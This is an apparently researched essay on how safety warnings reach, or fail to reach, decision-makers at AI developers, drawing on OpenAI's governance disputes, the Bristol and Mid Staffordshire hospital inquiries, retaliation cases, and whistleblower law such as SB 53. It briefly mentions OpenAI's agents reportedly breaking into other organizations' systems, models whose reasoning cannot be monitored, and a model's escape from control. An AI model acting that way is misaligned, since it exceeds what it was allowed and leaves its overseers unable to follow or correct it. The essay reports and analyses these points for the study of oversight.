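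Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022, testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. She also testified that directors were routinely left uninformed about major developments, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that another former director, Shivon Zilis, also criticised the launch of ChatGPT without notice to the board. Zilis has children with Musk, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

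OpenAI presented ChatGPT at the time as a research preview, and its managers may not have thought it needed the board's attention. Nothing in this testimony shows that a safety employee had a warning about ChatGPT that failed to reach the directors. The harm was less direct, because directors who don't know that a launch is coming can't ask the safety staff what they think of it.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board to review risky releases. In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. This is the best-established of the three cases because Microsoft eventually conceded the main fact.

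Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Sam Altman had not told the truth about whether a new model needed review by the deployment safety board, Particle News reported. Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board could not accept such conduct. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's facts were true, Piedmont Exedra explained, so his opinion is not evidence that they were.

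Murati's account deserves more weight than Molo's because she described her own dealings with Altman and had mixed views of him. She testified that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Yet she had supported his return after the board removed him in November 2023, because she feared that the company would fall apart. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, had voted for the removal and so had a reason to defend it. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

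If Murati is right, the GPT-4 Turbo case was individual secrecy in Vaughan's sense, and better reporting lines alone would not have prevented it. Such secrecy could also silence people who were neither afraid nor resigned. Evaluators can object to a release during its safety review, but if a chief executive tells colleagues that no review is needed, the evaluators may never learn that there was a decision to object to.

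Toner's remark that she was used to the board being poorly informed suggests another problem, closer to structural secrecy. OpenAI's directors did not work at the company day to day, and they relied heavily on Altman for information about it. Even an honest chief executive would have had to choose what to tell them, and would probably have left out some things that seemed minor to him but would have worried them. NASA's senior officials relied on the project groups in much the same way to understand the foam. Directors in that position can't tell from the reports they receive what has been left out, so they need to hear directly from some employees.

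## What hospitals show about experts and administrators

A hospital board depends on senior doctors to tell it whether treatment is good, much as OpenAI's directors depended on Altman for information about the company. The medical profession has traditionally dealt with this by letting doctors judge doctors. Sociologists call this professional autonomy, the right of an occupation to judge its own work without control by employers, customers or other outsiders.

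The sociologist Eliot Freidson, in *Medical Personnel*, distinguished the terms of doctors' work from its content. A government may decide how its health service employs doctors, but almost everywhere doctors decide which treatments are acceptable and what recruits must learn. *The Professional Dominance Perspective Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988) quotes Freidson's 1970 definition of a profession as an occupation that "gains control over the determination of the substance of its own work". Members of a profession keep that control by persuading everyone else that they are unusually trustworthy.

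In *Structure in 5's* (1980), the management scholar Henry Mintzberg described the professional bureaucracy, a kind of organization that includes hospitals and universities. Its highly trained staff do the main work with little supervision from managers or even from one another. They can work this way because they learned standard skills before they arrived. Managers have power only if they belong to the profession and keep its members' support. Mintzberg thought this structure suited work that is complex but stable, since skills need time to settle into standard procedures.

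### What stands behind a doctor's judgement

Law and professional regulation support a doctor who refuses an administrator's instruction. The state grants licensed doctors a monopoly on tasks such as prescribing drugs, so a hospital can't give that work to a more compliant person without a licence. In Britain the General Medical Council (GMC) keeps the register of doctors, as a Privy Council judgment on BAILII explains, and can restrict a doctor's registration to protect the public. It also investigates and prosecutes doctors whose fitness to practise is in doubt (Pilgerstorfer, 2025, *Dr Visalakshmi Suresh & Ors v General Medical Council*). The GMC publishes standards of conduct, so a doctor can appeal to rules the employer did not write.

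Training also teaches doctors that they have a duty to the patient. In a University of Kansas study that Freidson describes, teachers kept reminding medical students that a mistake could endanger a life and that the doctor must personally take the blame. A doctor who tells a manager that the patient comes first can expect other doctors to agree.

The same supports make it hard for doctors to correct one another. Freidson and a colleague studied a large group practice and found that its doctors mostly kept their complaints about colleagues to themselves. The practice had no sanction between a private word and expulsion. Elsewhere, the usual sanction was to stop referring patients to a distrusted colleague, which Freidson called the boycott. A boycotted doctor ends up practising out of his critics' sight, among others with similar standards, and his work does not improve.

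### Bristol, 1988 to 1995

Two surgeons at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, James Wisheart and Janardan Dhasmana, performed open-heart surgery on children as well as adults. The children's heart specialists worked in a separate hospital up a steep hill. Stephen Bolsin joined the infirmary as a consultant anaesthetist in September 1988. He soon noticed that the operations and the children's time on the bypass machine were both longer than he had seen at the Brompton Hospital.

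The public inquiry later set out who had raised concerns and who had answered them in a chapter of its report, the Bristol Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns*. It includes the unit's own death rates for open-heart surgery on children under one:

| Period | Bristol | National figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 26.5% | 21.8% (1984–86) |
| 1988 | 37.9% | 22% (1984–87) |
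| 1989/90 report | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| 1990 | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| 1991 | 30% | 15.8% (1990) |

Each year's numbers were small, and Wisheart attributed the gap to a few complex procedures. According to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report Summary*, the doctors drew false comfort from the 1990 figure, which proved to be an exception.

In August 1990 Bolsin wrote to John Roylance, the hospital's general manager and later its chief executive, about the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust. In the letter he said that infant mortality was "one of the highest in the country". Roylance telephoned him but discussed only the application. Bolsin said that Wisheart then rebuked him at a meeting for taking information to outsiders, but Wisheart denied that the meeting took place. The next summer Bolsin wrote in the minutes of an audit meeting that people had thought mortality was "reaching crisis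 proportions" before it improved. A fellow anaesthetist told him never to produce minutes again.

In 1992 Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, began to tabulate results for 233 children. Over the next two years Bolsin and his allies approached professors, clinical directors, managers and the Department of Health. Nobody told him he was wrong to collect data, but several people told him to check his figures and share them with the surgeons. He resisted because he thought this might limit his access to data. The inquiry judged his data broadly accurate, although he had made a significant error by misclassifying four deaths.

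Attempts to discuss the results openly kept failing. At a meeting in January 1994, Stephen Pryn, an intensive-care consultant, questioned some figures and was told his data "must be rubbish". In April the anaesthetists' director, Christopher Monk, took Wisheart, Bolsin and the professor of cardiac surgery, Gianni Angelini, to dinner to discuss the children's results. Monk asked whether anyone had concerns. Neither Bolsin nor Angelini replied, and the conversation turned to football. Three days later Wisheart told the hospital trust's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children.

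That summer Monk took Roylance a letter in which the anaesthetists described "unacceptably high mortality" in one operation on newborns and asked for a review. Roylance did not recall the letter, but the inquiry concluded that he had refused to read it. In July Bolsin gave Peter Doyle, a Department of Health doctor, an envelope of data during a taxi ride. Doyle filed it without looking at the data, though he wrote to the hospital asking for reassurance.

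On 11 January 1995 nine doctors met to discuss an operation on Joshua Loveday, who was 18 months old. They agreed that there was no clinical reason to cancel it. Only Bolsin dissented, for what Wisheart remembered as "institutional reasons". Wisheart knew that Roylance was considering an independent review of the unit. He said he did not mention this because it might have put more pressure on Dhasmana, who was due to operate. Joshua died after the surgery the next day. The inquiry had little doubt that the doctors would have made other arrangements if they had known about the possible review.

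The inquiry's statisticians estimated that between 30 and 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than would have died in a typical English unit. No one can tell from this estimate which children would have lived elsewhere. A later review of case notes found few major problems with surgical technique and more with the organization of care, especially in intensive care. Bolsin was right about the results, but the surgeons' skill probably explained less of them than the argument at the time suggested.

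### Doctors against doctors

Administrators at Bristol, if anything, interfered too little with the doctors, and didn't overrule them to save money. Roylance was a doctor himself and believed that managers should respect clinical freedom. He told the inquiry that he was not in the business of "herding cats". When someone brought him a concern about heart surgery, he relied on Wisheart's advice, even though Wisheart's own results were part of the concern.

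In 1992 Wisheart was medical director, a clinical director and chair of the hospital's medical committee, and he still operated on adults and children. According to BBC News' *What the doctors got wrong*, he also held two of the three "wise men" posts to which doctors normally took their worries. The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* concluded that he was too close to the issues to act objectively as a manager. The inquiry's members had heard of a "club culture" in which careers depended on fitting in.

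The medical staff were divided among themselves. Anaesthetists worked with every kind of surgeon and were used to seeing other specialists' work, but surgeons did not expect anaesthetists to audit them. Younger consultants from major centres thought the older ones had fallen behind, and the older ones thought the newcomers were not deferential enough. Nurses were even less likely to be heard. Two theatre nurses thought they could protest only by withdrawing from a type of operation.

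Senior staff knew that the service needed to change, and had long planned to hire a specialist surgeon and move all the children's care to one site. The inquiry saw a danger in this, because people who believed a solution was coming could mistake a warning that conditions were unacceptable for a complaint that they were less than ideal. A developer working on better safeguards for its next model could misunderstand a warning about the current one in the same way.

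Professional status protected people on both sides. Hospital consultants had what the inquiry called virtually a job for life, which made it hard to remove a surgeon with poor results. That security probably also helped Bolsin persist for years with a campaign that irritated his seniors.

Outside bodies did not provide the missing oversight. The national group that funded specialist units thought health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons was monitoring quality, while the College thought the funding group or the hospital was. Other children's heart units had similar shortages but better results, so a lack of money doesn't explain the failure.

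### Mid Staffordshire, 2005 to 2009

At Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in the English Midlands, the administrators' priorities crowded out care. The trust wanted foundation trust status, which gives a hospital more independence from government, and had to show that its finances were sound. Meanwhile, some patients went without help eating, drinking or washing.

Robert Francis, the barrister who led the public inquiry, blamed the failure partly on the board's focus on national waiting-time targets, balanced finances and foundation status. HFMA, an association for health-service finance staff, quoted his view that the savings imposed "year after year" had profoundly affected the trust's ability to provide safe care. Neither the board nor the wider health service had thought the trust's financial problems remarkable. Because each round of savings looked ordinary, people may have found it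 harder to say which one had gone too far.

In the statement that Health Policy Insight published, Francis also said the board had failed to tackle senior doctors' "disengagement" from managerial and leadership responsibilities. A doctor who avoids management still controls the treatment of individual patients, but other people decide how many nurses will be on the ward. At Bristol a few senior doctors had too much power over the hospital, whereas at Mid Staffordshire they had largely left its management to others.

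The regional health authority and the Department of Health had examined the trust before it gained foundation trust status. Local scrutiny groups found no systemic failings, according to the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013). The failings came to light partly through death rates, but mainly because a group of patients and relatives kept complaining. In March 2009 the Healthcare Commission, then the hospital regulator, published the highly critical report that led to the first Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Inquiry.

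Targets can help patients, who suffer when they wait too long. But a target gives a board a number to defend, while managers struggle to use soft evidence such as a relative's account of a neglected patient. According to the BBC's *Robert Francis*, Francis said a year after his report that frontline staff still felt pressure to meet targets.

### Clinicians who also manage

One remedy for both failures is a hybrid role, in which a clinician also holds a management post. K. Surgeon (1990), in *Managing in a Professional Bureaucracy*, argued that a "dual hierarchy" often separates hospital professionals from managers, and that each group must inhabit the other's world. A doctor in management is meant to carry clinical concerns upward, but may also absorb the managers' priorities and pass them down.

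Gerry McGivern and colleagues (2015) studied doctors in management posts in the English health service. Those who took a post as a temporary duty mostly defended their profession's traditional freedoms, while those who embraced management questioned those freedoms and used their position to regulate other doctors. Embracing management can therefore be consistent with clinical values, since someone has to be willing to confront a colleague when too many of that colleague's patients are dying.

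Wisheart shielded a clinical service, including his own work in it, from both managers and colleagues. He didn't pass the anaesthetists' concerns upward, but he didn't simply adopt a manager's view of costs either. An older study by Mary Goss, which Freidson summarises, suggests that such deference to colleagues was common. In the medical hierarchy Goss observed, senior doctors reviewed other doctors' cases and had the formal right to give orders, but they rarely did. Instead they gave advice, which the junior doctor only had to consider. Mintzberg's account explains this reluctance, because a manager who needs the professionals' support can't easily discipline them.

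Hybrids at Bristol also lacked time and training. The clinical director of surgery told the inquiry that he dropped in on the directorate perhaps twice a day, for five or ten minutes. Consultants traditionally did not interfere in one another's clinical judgement, and the inquiry thought this might explain why Wisheart did not stop Dhasmana from operating on Joshua Loveday. But as medical director, Wisheart had a duty to intervene.

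The GMC found both surgeons guilty of serious professional misconduct, as MedBound Times' *Inside the Bristol Royal Infirmary Scandal* recounts. It also struck Roylance off the register, although he had run the hospital rather than operated on patients. He appealed and lost, according to HSJ's *Roylance appeal to privy council fails*. The Privy Council held that a doctor who does administrative work in a hospital still has a doctor's duties.

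The inquiry disagreed. Its members thought a doctor who had moved fully into management should be able to put aside the duty to any particular patient and take up a manager's duty to all of them. This is a fair description of the job, but the inquiry also found that nobody had set criteria that senior health managers must meet to get or keep their posts. If doctors gave up their professional duties on promotion, they would gain power over patients' safety and answer to fewer people for it. The Privy Council's rule seems better, at least until managers have their own regulator.

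### Is AI safety a profession?

Safety staff at AI developers often choose their own tests and interpret the results, but they may have no say in whether the company releases the model. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* distinguishes this kind of autonomy from dominance, noting that many occupations control their own work without having much power. Doctors also have dominance, because they direct the work of other hospital staff.

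Nobody needs a licence to evaluate a model or approve its release. If an evaluator refuses to endorse a launch, the company can ask a colleague, hire a consultant or change its procedure. Safety staff may have some leverage because good AI researchers are scarce, but an employer can wait until they are easier to hire.

The field also lacks the standard training on which Mintzberg's professional bureaucracy depends. Its members come from machine learning, security, philosophy and elsewhere, and they disagree about what counts as evidence. AI developers look more like what Mintzberg called an adhocracy, which he associated with complex work in a fast-changing environment. In an adhocracy, experts from different fields form project teams and work out the method as they go. An anaesthetist can point out that a surgeon has departed from accepted practice, but an evaluator often has to defend the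 method as well as the result. Introducing a licensing exam too early could do harm, because one written in 2024 would have tested methods that are inadequate for newer models.

Computing societies publish ethical codes, but an engineer can ignore them and keep working. Safety frameworks are more specific, but the employer writes them and can revise them. No regulator keeps a register of safety researchers from which it could remove someone.

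A regulator would not be enough by itself. Until a law passed in 1995, the GMC could act on serious misconduct, criminal convictions or ill health, but had no separate power to deal with poor performance. So during the Bristol years it was badly equipped for the problem Bolsin had found.

A duty that outranks the employer is the hardest support for AI developers to copy. A doctor owes it to a particular patient, whose relatives may complain. Patients and their families exposed the failures at Mid Staffordshire. OpenAI declared in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but humanity has no obvious way to complain about a breach. People harmed by a model may never connect the harm to a release decision, and the possible victims of a future model don't yet know they are at risk.

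Safety staff do have a community whose good opinion matters to them. Its members can mount something like the boycott Freidson described by refusing to work for a developer they distrust. His warning also applies here, because the developer loses its critics and keeps operating, and over time like-minded people gather in separate companies with different standards. The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI fits this pattern, although researchers at rival AI companies probably know far more about one another's work than Freidson's isolated circles of doctors did.

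Making AI safety a profession would strengthen its members against product managers, but it would not help a junior evaluator who thought a senior safety researcher was wrong. Bolsin and Wisheart were both licensed consultants with a duty to the same children. Wolinsky suggested that, by neglecting its promise to regulate itself, the medical profession may threaten its autonomy more than outside forces do. AI safety professionals would need to show that they could judge one another before they had much claim to autonomy.

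### Safety researchers who become executives

Some safety researchers now run the organizations they once warned, or hold senior posts in them. An executive with this background can recognize a serious test result without having it simplified. For instance, when OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems could explain which standard the model had missed.

But expertise can end an argument too soon. The Kansas researchers found that in medicine only someone with more experience could rebut an argument based on experience. An evaluator who argues with a founder of the field about a release is much like a young anaesthetist questioning a senior surgeon. A board may also accept an expert's reassurance more readily than an ordinary manager's, as Roylance accepted Wisheart's.

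In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. The appointment meant that the same person helped direct the company's research and judged whether it met the safety policy. Nothing suggests that Kaplan has behaved as Wisheart did. Anthropic's policy at least provides for complaints about the officer to reach the board, whereas at Bristol the usual routes for complaints led back to Wisheart.

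Roylance, a hospital chief executive, could lose his professional registration because he was still a doctor, but an AI executive with a safety background has no registration to lose. A safety researcher who joins management keeps a reputation among former peers, and perhaps a conscience shaped by safety work, but no outside body can enforce the standards behind either. The Bristol inquiry thought that Roylance should have sought a second opinion on the heart surgery. A board that relies on a former safety researcher has the same reason to seek one, particularly when the disputed method is the one that made the executive's reputation.

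## Telling retaliation from legitimate discipline

Researchers at American AI developers have much less job security than Stephen Bolsin had as a hospital consultant at Bristol. In California, as in nearly every other state, an employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. Disputes over a safety researcher's dismissal are therefore mostly about the real reason, and the employer holds most of the evidence.

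### What counts as retaliation

Retaliation is harm that an employer does to an employee because he or she raised a concern. To establish it, someone has to show that

- the employee raised a concern that a law or the employer's own rules protect;
- the people who acted against the employee knew about the concern;
- the employee suffered harm, such as dismissal, demotion or a formal warning;
- the employer did the harm because of the concern.

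Most whistleblower laws require only that the employee reasonably believed the danger was real, so Bolsin could have met that test despite misclassifying four deaths. Who receives the warning often matters more. An employee may be legally protected if she sends it to a regulator but not if she posts the same words online.

The hardest part is usually proving that the employer punished someone for speaking up. Managers rarely write that down, so courts look at the timing and at whether the employer's explanation keeps changing. The best evidence is how the employer treated people who broke the same rule without raising any concern. If they kept their jobs, breaking the rule probably wasn't the real reason for the firing. Even when the employee did break the rule, citing it is a pretext if the employer would have overlooked it in anyone else.

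Raising a concern doesn't excuse everything an employee does. A researcher who copies a model's weights to a home computer to prove a point about safety puts them at risk of theft, even if the motive is good. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get them back. Leaks also make managers invite fewer people to meetings, and they may leave out safety staff.

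### When the job is to share information

A nurse can report a filthy ward without revealing anything valuable to a rival hospital, but AI safety work can require sharing commercially valuable information. Developers invite outside evaluators in because their own staff may share blind spots, and those evaluators can't judge a model without details of its training, its behaviour and sometimes its private reasoning. Someone inside the company has to decide, often several times a day, how much to tell them. A message that reveals slightly too much could be normal work, an act of dissent and a security breach at the same time.

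In these cases a company can honestly say that it punished an employee for how they raised a concern, not for the concern itself. That distinction is fair if the employee had another way to raise the concern that was likely to work. If sharing the information was the only way to get the problem examined, punishing the employee for sharing it amounts to punishing them for raising the concern.

The two sides may also see the recipients differently. An alignment researcher may see an evaluator at another organization as a trusted, longtime colleague, while the company's security team sees an outsider with an encrypted phone.

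### Google, 2020 to 2021

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several other researchers wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases they learn from training data. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions for doing so and said that if Google could not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. She also criticized the company's record on diversity in a message to an internal mailing list.

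In December Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that her message to the list was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored relevant research. Colleagues answered that reviewers had often approved papers at shorter notice.

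If those colleagues were right, Google had enforced the two-week rule selectively. That is good evidence that managers disliked the paper, but weaker evidence of why Gebru lost her job, because the company cited her message to the list as its reason for ending her employment immediately. Her criticism of how Google treated women and minorities had a stronger claim to legal protection than her paper did, because American law already protected complaints about workplace discrimination but gave no specific protection to warnings about AI.

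Google locked Mitchell out of its systems in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. She had used a script to search her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

An employee who suspects selective treatment may be able to prove it only with documents, but a bulk search can collect private information about people uninvolved in the dispute. American courts tend to ask how the employee got the documents, how many she took and whom she gave them to. Outsiders can't apply that test to Mitchell because Google did not publish a list of what she had taken. Google also kept the findings of its inquiry into Gebru's departure private.

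### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The firings followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what the two had leaked, according to Silicon UK. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

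Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was not protecting its model weights and algorithmic secrets well enough against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared it with the board. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying, "I got an official HR warning for sharing the memo with the board." By his account, HR also called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. Before his dismissal, the company questioned him about his views on safety, the Superalignment team's loyalty and what he had done while the board was trying to remove Altman.

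The alleged leak was a separate matter. Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety measures for comment, after checking it for sensitive material. He said this was normal practice at OpenAI. The company told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

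The warning looks more like retaliation than the dismissal does. A company's directors are entitled to hear that its secrets are at risk, and if Aschenbrenner described the warning accurately, OpenAI disciplined him for telling them. The reason for the dismissal is much less clear. Questions about loyalty suggest that managers were interested in more than the suspected leak, although a leak investigator might also ask whom the suspect was close to. thezvi took the questions as a sign that OpenAI saw "anything but blind loyalty" as a threat, but was relying on Aschenbrenner's account. Aschenbrenner may also have lost his job mainly for being on the losing side of the fight over Altman, which would be unfair but would not be retaliation for a safety concern.

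### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that equity was worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose was most of his family's wealth.

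Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, made the terms public that month. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that contained such provisions, though he may not have read them closely. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from their promises.

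These agreements don't fit the definition of retaliation, because OpenAI made the same threat to everyone who left, and made it before anyone had raised a concern. They may have silenced more people than a dismissal would. A dismissed researcher can complain in public and attract reporters, but nobody can count the former employees who stayed silent to protect their equity.

OpenAI could protect its secrets with an ordinary confidentiality clause, so security doesn't justify a ban on disparagement. Such a ban stops former employees from criticizing the company even when they rely only on public information.

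### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said its investigation found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The newspaper did not name them at first but later used anonymous sources to identify them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026).

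Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, Balesni at the evaluator Apollo Research, and Wang at the British government's AI Security Institute. Korbak and Balesni studied monitorability, which is whether people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Both had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, described Wang as a program manager. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

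Each of them has since given the reason that OpenAI offered, and an answer to it:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were wrong |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property |
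| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |

Korbak said OpenAI told him this verbally and put nothing in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time, that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while the work went on. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree not to build models that people can't monitor. He had discussed this with directors and senior executives, and understood that they supported it.

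They also denied being the source for a 1 September article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said they had no motive for that leak because the article had undermined their own work on limits between companies. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

The researchers ended the letter by asking OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise of employee-like access for independent evaluators, preserve the monitorability of its models, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

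OpenAI denied retaliation. In an internal memo the company gave to reporters, an unnamed research leader praised the three and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." On 9 October the company said in a post on X that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke clear policies. It also said it agreed with their recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reported that a spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. But the spokesperson did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that METR declined to comment.

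Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had examined the Hugging Face incident with METR. Many people who work on sensitive subjects use that setting routinely. It also deletes evidence that could show whether a message contained secrets, which hurts an innocent employee as much as an investigator.

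On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that they also asked what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They wanted answers by 13 November. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but their questions show that they did not know what the researchers had disclosed either.

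### Weighing the two accounts

Several facts count against the idea that OpenAI punished the three for their opinions. Korbak and colleagues noted in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, or "pacing", a term Wang had coined. OpenAI did not dismiss everyone who signed. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had also publicly favoured limits on development. Shortly before the dismissals, according to Free Press Journal, police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which gave the company a new reason to worry about its security.

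Other facts support the researchers. Two of them had investigated an incident that badly embarrassed the company, and they lost their jobs while outsiders were still asking questions about it. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he talked to METR, although it had appointed him to do that. Publicly, OpenAI neither linked the dismissals to METR nor ruled out a link. A spokesperson said the misconduct went "beyond" sharing information with an evaluator, which most naturally means that such sharing was part of it.

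The reasons also differ from person to person. Sending too much to an evaluator and opening an executive's email are unrelated acts, and a company might discover both in the same week by coincidence. It might also have decided to remove three people and then looked for something to use against each. Knowing when the investigation began and what prompted it would help to distinguish these explanations, as would knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who used disappearing messages or kept access to an inbox after they stopped needing it.

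If Wang's account is accurate, OpenAI's case for dismissing her is the weakest of the three. She reported her own mistake at once, and dismissing people who do that discourages others from reporting theirs. But OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and Wang may have left something out.

The dismissals can frighten other employees even if they were fully justified. A researcher who doesn't know which message got Korbak fired can't tell which of her own messages are safe, and the cautious response is to stop talking to evaluators. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing secrets by publishing the rule it says the dismissed employees broke.

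### What the law protects

The most relevant law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest models. As enacted, its whistleblower provisions cover employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They do not cover contractors, or a product manager or receptionist who happens to discover a danger.

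Under SB 53, a covered employee may disclose information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53, for instance by not following its own published safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight,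 or a model's escape from control.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it, and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. The monthly updates address the problem Rodney Rocha had at NASA, when nobody answered his first email.

Any employee in California can also use an older, broader state law that protects people who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior. It is less useful to people who report dangers that no law forbids.

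From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The Directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. They can report inside the company or directly to an authority. They may go public if a proper report brought no adequate response, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for a justified reason. But the Directive works through member states' laws, so someone dismissed in San Francisco would probably find it hard to use.

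In May 2025 US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors. It would protect reports about dangers to public safety and national security, and reports of weak security that might let someone steal AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo closely fits that last category. Employers could not use a contract to make people give up these rights. The bill gives no protection until Congress enacts it, so the October 2026 dispute depends mainly on Californian law.

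### Applying SB 53 to the October dismissals

Suppose the three researchers sued under SB 53. They would have to prove the following:

| What they would have to prove | What would help them | What would stand in their way |
|---|---|---|
| They were covered employees | All three worked on the risks of advanced models | OpenAI could argue that managing a program is not managing risk |
| They made a protected disclosure | Balesni took his worries about monitorability to executives | METR, Redwood and the public are not on the list of recipients |
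| They had reasonable cause to believe that there was catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organizations' systems | A general trend towards less monitorable models may not be "specific" |
| The disclosure contributed to the dismissal | The timing, and reasons given only aloud | Hundreds of colleagues with similar views kept their jobs |

The biggest obstacle to a retaliation claim is who received the information. OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for mishandling information, and the reported mishandling involved people outside the company. SB 53 would not protect what the researchers told METR, even if all of it was true, important and harmless. They would need to identify a separate warning that they gave to a manager, an executive or an official, and then show that OpenAI dismissed them partly because of it. Nothing they have published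 describes such a warning in enough detail. Their own account may even make a claim harder, since they wrote that they could raise concerns and disagree openly until their dismissal.

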